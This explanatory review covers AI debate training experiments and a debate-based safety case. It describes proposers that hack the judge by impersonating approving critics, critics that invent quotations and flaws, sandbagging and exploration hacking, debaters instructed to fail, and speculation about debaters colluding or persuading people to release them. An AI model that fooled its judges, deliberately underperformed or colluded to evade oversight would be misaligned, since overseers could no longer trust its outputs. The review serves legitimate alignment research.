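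Simpler remedies did worse than having no critic. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the proposer hacked the judge faster. When the proposer had to write in short, numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws or used a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. This conclusion fits poorly with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N tests, where ordinary critiques helped and choosing them more carefully added little. The Qwen researchers also mention forthcoming results suggesting that a fixed critic may do better than a trained one. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic.

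### What the unopposed proposer learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge, or of an imaginary critic, approving of the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found such comments in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

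In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters.

The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or already typed, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible piles. It then assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and that the secretary would type it first. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type it after some or all of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all 128 piles gives 704.

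The proposer never considered this. Its solution went on for several more paragraphs, in which an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge approved of the logic, and it included the remark "Easy win." In the vote that Kenton and colleagues published, the real judge repeated the argument and accepted 128.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar failure in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which also learned from a judge's verdicts without an opponent. After one round of training, the original judge accepted 89% of the smallest model's wrong answers, up from 65%, and 93% of those from a model with 8 billion parameters, up from 44%. The number of wrong answers barely changed.

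Replacing the judge might not help. Judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before training, including 117 that none of them had accepted. However, Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants whose tricks worked less well on a different judge.

### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it stopped impersonating the judge. The critic developed two main strategies, one of which was to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify.

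In a successful example from Kenton and colleagues, the problem asked for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer derived a condition that any solution must meet, took the smallest value the condition allowed and assumed that three suitable numbers would produce it. The critic replied that at this value the relevant equation has only one real root, but a solution requires three positive roots. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The critic helped as intended, by directing the judge to a step that the judge could check for itself.

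The critic's other strategy was to quibble over the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. It was still worthwhile because every vote added to the critic's reward.

An accurate objection can mislead the judge in this game, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer. To be sure of its verdict, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than confirming that a step is missing. Critics therefore have a reason to point out real but harmless gaps in correct solutions.

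The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and mention only flaws that changed the answer. It also said that misleading the judge would be a failure. A second version told the critic to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was correct. The instruction to be honest affected how critics behaved at first, but after training, critics with either prompt attacked and quibbled in the same way because the reward determined what they learned.

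Not every bluff succeeded. In another published example, the proposer correctly found two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic falsely alleged a contradiction in how the proposer had dealt with a special case, and said that there might be other solutions. The judge checked the special case and both answers, and sided with the proposer.

It isn't clear how often the critic knew that its objections were poor. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to judge solutions itself, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The underlying model could therefore tell many correct solutions from wrong ones, but that doesn't show what the critic in the main runs believed when it made a particular objection.

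The same test included a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant supporting the solution or attacking it. This critic improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. If so, training a critic to be honest may be difficult even when the reward for honesty is perfect, because the critic still has to persuade an unreliable judge.

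Tricks may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, proposers trained on the true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while those trained on the judge's verdicts kept much more of their success at winning reward. Intuitively, this may be because a proposer can exploit much the same weakness in the judge on every problem but needs different mathematics for each one. This could also explain why an all-purpose attack spread so quickly among critics in the Qwen runs.

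### Word limits and an extra round

The DeepMind results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic nearly always wins, correct and wrong solutions get almost the same reward, so the proposer can learn little from it.

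Training was stable when critiques were limited to 150 words or fewer. The limit was set in the prompt and enforced with a penalty that grew with the number of extra words. At the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

The limits restrict honest explanations as much as padding. A critic with 100 words can say that a value is unattainable, but it may not have room to explain a subtle error to a judge that can't work out the details. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters, and they list less restrictive ways to balance the game as a priority for future work.

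The critic also behaved much worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem by itself. The critic relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely said that the proposer had misread the question, and put its claims in bold and capital letters. The judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, but the critic still swayed it easily.

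Letting the proposer reply made the weak judge more reliable. Its MCC was most stable in debates with a rebuttal, less stable with a critique alone and least stable without a critic, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weak judge's results nearly matched the accuracy the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. The normal judge did not benefit from the rebuttal.

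The extra round did not make the debaters more civil. In its rebuttal, the proposer answered in capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because it now had to compare two conflicting accounts of the same step. In one published debate, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a derivative but didn't say what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge agreed.

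### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments appear to contradict each other, since debate made the judge worse in the Qwen runs but protected it in the DeepMind runs. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models and problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and its judges found most solutions easy to assess. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which made it artificially weak. Their own model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

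That may explain why a critic contributed more in the DeepMind runs, but it doesn't fully explain why critics in the Qwen runs turned to spurious attacks. Other differences seem at least as important:

- The Qwen critics could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words, while the DeepMind critics had at most 150 words. Without that limit, the DeepMind critics also overwhelmed the judge.
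- Llama 3.1 8B is a much weaker judge than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with its private reasoning turned on. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critics also turned to bluffing.
- In the long Qwen debates, the critic had two turns and spoke last. In the DeepMind debates with a rebuttal, the proposer spoke last, so a back-stab was impossible.

The two experiments therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, a critic rewarded for rejections learned to attack solutions whether or not they were correct, and the damage depended on the judge and the rules. This fits the proposal by Elasky and colleagues that, with untrained debaters, debate helps when the judge checks the critic's claims. The normal DeepMind judge worked through those claims, while the weakened one tended to accept them.

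A better judge does not fully solve the problem, though. The Qwen judge began with near-perfect accuracy but still rejected more correct solutions as training continued. Nobody has tested the same models with and without word limits while also changing who speaks last, so it remains uncertain how much each matters. In an October 2026 review of this work, Carro and colleagues describe debate as a promising way to train models but say that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is still an open problem.

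The experiments also had different baselines for harm. Without a critic, the DeepMind proposer's accuracy eventually fell, so a critic that only kept the judge steady was a clear improvement. In the shorter Qwen runs, accuracy was still rising without a critic, so the judge's decline under debate looked more like a problem the critic had introduced.

### Does a dishonest critic matter?

After training, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind would keep only the proposer's first answer. They conclude in their post that they mostly don't care what the critic does, as long as it pushes the proposer towards correct and well-behaved answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client, guilty or not. They would consider the debate to be working as intended even if the critic lied. A real flaw usually makes for a more effective attack than an invented one, so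 the proposer's best protection is an answer without real flaws.

The training results give this argument some support. In the Qwen runs, proposer accuracy rose even as the judge rejected more of the correct solutions. In the DeepMind runs with the weakened judge, the proposer improved about as much when Kenton and colleagues explicitly told the critic to mislead the judge as when they did not. The Qwen researchers accept that dishonest critiques may be tolerable if only the proposer's answers matter, but they also say judge hacking may be their most important finding.

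Training can tolerate only so much lying, and developers may not see when it reaches that limit. The proposer learns only while correct answers do better than wrong ones. In mathematics, researchers can notice when this stops by checking answers against a key. But on a task such as writing a research proposal, a falling win rate for the proposer could mean that its work is getting worse or that the critic is getting better at bluffing, and the judge's verdicts alone don't show which.

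An answer that survives dishonest attacks is also not necessarily the best answer. Suppose a proposer summarises some research and mentions that one study was small. A critic could quote this as an admission that the whole summary is unreliable. If the judge believes the critic, the proposer will learn to leave the caveat out. Critics can do less of this damage on contest problems with a single correct answer, so the mathematics results may make dishonest critics look safer than they would be on other tasks.

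Kenton and colleagues are uneasy about their critics too. They had hoped for forceful arguments about real mistakes. The critics produced some, but they also wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues worry that the word limits needed to control this may also suppress substantive criticism and let subtle errors through. The post also suggests that developers could sometimes run the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour. The critic's honesty would then matter directly, because a critic that objects to everything will raise constant false alarms.

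The most serious difficulty is that debate training can itself reward cheating. The team fears that a model rewarded for cheating on its tasks might learn more generally that the end justifies the means, and they want debate to catch the cheating before training reinforces it. But in their experiments one model played both proposer and critic, so when the critic won votes with an invented quotation, training reinforced that behaviour in the same weights that produce the proposer's answers. Discarding the critic's text after training doesn't remove what the model learned by writing it.

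Lying as a critic may make the model less honest as a proposer, but testing this would take more than measuring the accuracy of its answers to mathematics problems. Using different prompts for the two roles might stop the lying from carrying over. Giving the critic its own weights would do this more reliably, but Kenton and colleagues note that it would double the memory the models take up.

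## Debaters that do not try to win

Every guarantee for debate assumes that both sides want to win. A critic that loses reward by staying silent has a reason to object, so its silence is evidence that a solution is sound. Suppose half of Alice's solutions are correct, and Bob, the critic, exposes 90% of the wrong ones and never objects to a correct one. When he stays silent, the judge can be 91% sure that the solution is correct. If Bob throws 30% of debates by staying silent whatever he has found, the judge can be only 73% sure. If he is always silent, the judge can be only 50% sure, the same as before the debate. Bob's silence looks the same in all three cases, so the judge can't tell from the transcript how confident to be.

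Training suffers too, because it can only reinforce arguments that the model tries. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each question. If a strong argument turns up in 5% of attempts, at least one of the eight will contain it about a third of the time, and training can make it more common. If the model avoids the argument in all but one in a million attempts, it may never appear during training. Even a perfect judge would not help then, because it can't reward an argument that the model never makes.

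### Why a debater might argue badly

A debater that argues badly may be unable to do better. Its earlier training may have made it reluctant to defend a side it doesn't believe, which is probably why some debaters conceded in the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues. Someone may have instructed it to fail, or it may be sandbagging to serve an aim of its own.

These causes can produce identical transcripts, but tests can help tell them apart. A reluctant model should argue well for one side of a question and badly for the other. A model instructed to fail should stop failing when the experimenter deletes the instruction. To test for inability, researchers can train the model on the true answers and see whether it improves. When Kenton and colleagues did this with their 2026 critic, it learned to recognise wrong solutions, so it had not simply lacked the ability. A sandbagging model could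 defeat all of these tests by choosing when to fail and continuing to fail during the extra training.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Most debate experiments can't detect whether a debater is reluctant to defend an answer it doesn't believe, because the experimenters know which answer is true but not which one the debater believes. A model that believes the false answer it defends is not lying, and may argue as well as its opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore measured the models' beliefs before the debates.

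The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which at least one model's answer changed, which left 145. They describe this way of measuring beliefs as relatively weak, and there is no consensus on a better one.

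Before a debate, the researchers described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's belief, then asked the model which side it wanted to defend. In one case, the model put duty above retribution, and the supposed judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that such a judge would favour, but rarely switched when the researchers gave no description. The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, and the other two when they expected to argue alone as consultants.

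The description of the judge was fictitious. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. The models' choices therefore show what they predicted would win, but not whether those predictions were correct.

Each pair of models then debated all 145 questions, with three turns of about 200 words per debater. In the simultaneous version, every model argued both sides, and the judge read each debate in both orders. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

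However, for all four models, GPT-5 rated arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant than arguments for it. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without being told which one matched the model's belief. The arguments against the model's belief also tended to cite more evidence and to attack the opponent more. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI.

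### Was the weaker arguing deliberate?

The debaters were probably not holding back, and they may not have argued less well at all. The prompts described winning as the primary objective and forbade the debaters to concede. The models were also willing to abandon their beliefs to please a judge, as a debater that wanted to win would. A model that was holding back would be unlikely to write the better-rated arguments for the side it was trying to lose.

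The judge's opinions offer a simpler explanation. In the simultaneous debates, the judge's verdicts on a given question favoured the same side about 85% of the time, whichever debaters were arguing. The four debaters seem to have had similar moral priorities, and the judge, another model with similar training, may have shared them. If so, the debaters would win more often when arguing for what they believed, even if they argued both sides equally well. Some positions are also hard to defend. For example, one question was whether a court judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and even a very good argument for taking the bribe could lose.

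A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree, so that the judge hears each side from a model that believes it and from one that doesn't. The quality ratings need a similar check, because GPT-5's own views could affect them. The study shows that models win more often when they argue for what they believe, but not how much of this is due to their reluctance to argue the other side and how much to the judge's preferences. It contains no sign of sandbagging.

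The same study found a clear advantage for speaking second when debaters took turns. Each pair of models held 290 such debates. An unbiased judge would give the second speaker about 145 wins, and rarely more than 162. The second speaker won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so the speaking order could affect fewer of the results.

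In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had found no clear effect of letting one debater see the other's argument first. Their questions had correct answers, which may give a judge something to rely on besides the most recent speech. Because of the new result, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their 2026 experiments with people. The result also makes sandbagging harder to detect, since a debater that always speaks first may lose often even when it is trying as hard as it can.

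### Debaters with instructions to fail

In Cunha's *Debate with Sandbagging*, a pilot with 15 questions and a single run, judge accuracy fell when debaters on the correct side were told to underperform. The debaters were not trained, however, and training that rewards winning might remove this behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues tested this as part of the 2026 training runs in which a critic reduced reward hacking. They told the proposer to give a wrong final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to bring about the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones.

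At first the debaters obeyed, though not very skilfully. The proposer made unexplained leaps or gave an answer that its own working didn't support. Sometimes it revealed what it was doing, in one case by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The critic was vague, quibbled over the wording of the problem, missed obvious mistakes and conceded that bad mathematics was correct.

Accuracy therefore started much lower than usual, but training raised it to about the same peak as in runs with ordinary prompts. By then the proposer was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems, which Kenton and colleagues suspect was the easier way to win. Ordinary reward hacking still occurred when the judge was weakened and there was no critic. The proposer seems to have spent about the first fifth of training learning to disregard the instruction, and then began to exploit the judge.

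Under the weakened judge, the critic kept alleging arithmetic errors and other flaws that did not exist, and the judge accepted these claims. The judge's verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much with either critic.

The reward explains this difference. If Alice's solution is wrong, a critic that follows the instruction must defend it and so loses votes. If her solution is correct, the critic is instructed to attack it, and it already gains from every vote against her. Training therefore discouraged the critic from defending wrong solutions but not from inventing flaws in correct ones. The result is encouraging about instructions that conflict with the reward, but not about bad behaviour that the reward favours or doesn't affect.

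Kenton and colleagues call the experiment "a relatively mild stress test" and leave learned misbehaviour for later work. A model follows a prompt because earlier training rewarded it for following instructions, and it can learn to ignore a prompt that lowers its reward. These prompts also asked only for wrong answers or wrong verdicts, not for the debaters to resist training. The debaters presumably still gave some correct answers, which training could then reinforce.

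A model with a learned aim might understand that training threatens that aim. It could work out which arguments the judge would reward and avoid making them, or it could argue well during training and behave differently once deployed. Developers can delete a prompt that tells a model to lose, but they may not know that a learned aim exists or what triggers it. Failure can persist even when researchers induced it themselves. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that, in small models, weak judges slowed the removal of induced failure in one experiment and longer debates slowed it in another.

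### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 to identify what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours on a job that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

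The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play, so that neither could gain much by arguing differently.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small after deployment, because the developers keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions and keep retraining it on the results.
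4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The fourth claim limits the argument to settings where no single mistake is disastrous. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and 1% of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent chose those actions to do the most damage together. The claim might hold if successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes five. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading its sabotage over many runs, though copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages.

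The second claim depends on the judges and the rules, including whether debaters can win by obfuscating their arguments or exploiting errors that humans share. A debater could also define a term differently in different parts of an argument, as the dishonest side did with "displacement" in OpenAI's ice debates. Cross-examination catches this, but the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which does not.

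Sandbagging threatens the first claim. Developers can observe that the debaters' rewards have levelled off, but this may mean either that the debaters have found the best arguments or that they are avoiding some of them. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), Jacob Pfau, one of the sketch's four authors, said that showing convergence essentially requires blocking this avoidance, known as exploration hacking. The written sketch calls for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial reward.

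Nobody yet knows how to get such guarantees. Buhl and colleagues also admit that their reason for treating exploration hacking as the main obstacle is mostly a hunch. They list several ideas for detecting it:

- Developers could sample many arguments from a weaker model that they trust. If some of these would beat the arguments the debater uses, the debater has probably not explored as well as it could. But a trusted model may be unable to find the arguments that matter most.
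- They could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't leaving weaknesses in her arguments on purpose. This only works if Bob is trying to win, and in many designs Alice and Bob are the same model.
- They could train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or examine the debater's internal workings for signs that it stopped improving too early.

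Buhl and colleagues think it is still easier for a developer to show that the model isn't forgoing reward, whatever its motive, than to look directly for scheming, which is hard to define. However, this is useful only if the reward is sound. If the judge falls for tricks, a debater that explores more thoroughly will find more of them.

In the sketch, developers also check the finished paper. They train a version of the model to examine it, hold several debates about whether the paper contains false claims, and use it only if it survives them all. Repetition protects well against chance errors. If a false paper has a 20% chance of surviving one debate, its chance of surviving ten independent debates is about one in ten million. But if the debaters share a reason to let the paper through, it may be as likely to survive all ten debates as to survive one.

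### Objections to the safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Buhl and her co-authors worked, also published the sketch as a forum post. One commenter thought that debate could help at some levels of capability, but that most of the difficulty lay in getting the exploration guarantee. Suppose a model knows a 20-digit password that people could check but would never guess. Training won't find the password by trial and error, so the model will reveal it only if it is willing to. A guarantee strong enough to cover such cases would mean getting the model to share anything it knows that people could verify, and the commenter doubted that this was much easier than aligning the model.

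The same commenter pointed out that exploration may fail even if the debaters are not sandbagging. The tree of possible arguments is enormous, and debaters would probably keep improving slightly as long as training continued. Developers would need a way to tell when the debaters were good enough to bring out the information the model already contained.

Another commenter argued that debaters could value escaping human control more than any reward the game offers, and so cooperate to deceive the judge. He compared them to prisoners whom a dictator forces to compete. Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, was also worried about collusion, but replied that a debater that deliberately overlooks a flaw forgoes the reward for pointing it out. If developers could verify that more exploration would bring little extra reward, that would be some evidence against collusion. A judge model might also collude, which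 the sketch barely addresses. Buhl suggested that the judge could be much less capable than the debaters, perhaps too weak for exploration hacking.

Her answer identifies the right evidence to look for, but the reward alone may not deter collusion. A zero-sum reward removes one incentive for debaters to spare each other. But when one model plays both sides, its two rewards always add up to the same total, so throwing a debate does not lower its total reward. Training adjusts each role separately and would reinforce a critic that stopped colluding and exposed the flaw, but only after the critic had tried it. Preventing collusion therefore depends heavily on the exploration guarantee.

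A third commenter expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" and thought the AI systems would eventually persuade someone to let them out of the datacentre. Buhl agreed that the claim about low stakes was the weakest part of the sketch, partly because people might not keep the safeguards in place. She was also unsure whether honesty would win, but thought it had a better chance in debates that narrow to one sub-claim, because a debater can lose on a single manipulative argument and can't hide it among many others. She was more optimistic than the commenter that, for a period, other safeguards could contain the systems while debate caught subtler sabotage.

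Wei Dai worried that debaters might lead human judges, or the models that simulate them, to questions unlike any they had considered. People might then give confused answers or need a lot of time for philosophical reflection. Irving broadly agreed, and hoped for rules under which a debate reports uncertainty when its questions stray too far from familiar ones. He compared this to using Newtonian physics, which is wrong at extremes but reliable within the range where it has been tested. Dai replied that nobody can formally specify where our philosophical theories are reliable. Irving accepted that his approach would leave some of the AI systems' knowledge out of reach, and hoped that people could manage without it.

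### Training before relying on debate

In their post about the 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can to win. They think systems that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. To avoid part of this problem, they recommend debate mainly for training models that start out fairly well behaved.

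They expect such training to prevent collusion "locally". If both debaters are currently trying to win, a critic that begins to overlook flaws will lose votes, and training will push it back towards pointing them out. If the two models already collude, either could gain by exposing the other, but training can't reinforce that move if neither ever makes it.

Kenton and colleagues would also train models this way before using debate to catch bad behaviour after deployment. Developers would still need evidence from outside the debates that the model was not colluding at the start, because two colluding debaters could stage a convincing argument and still leave out the flaw that mattered.
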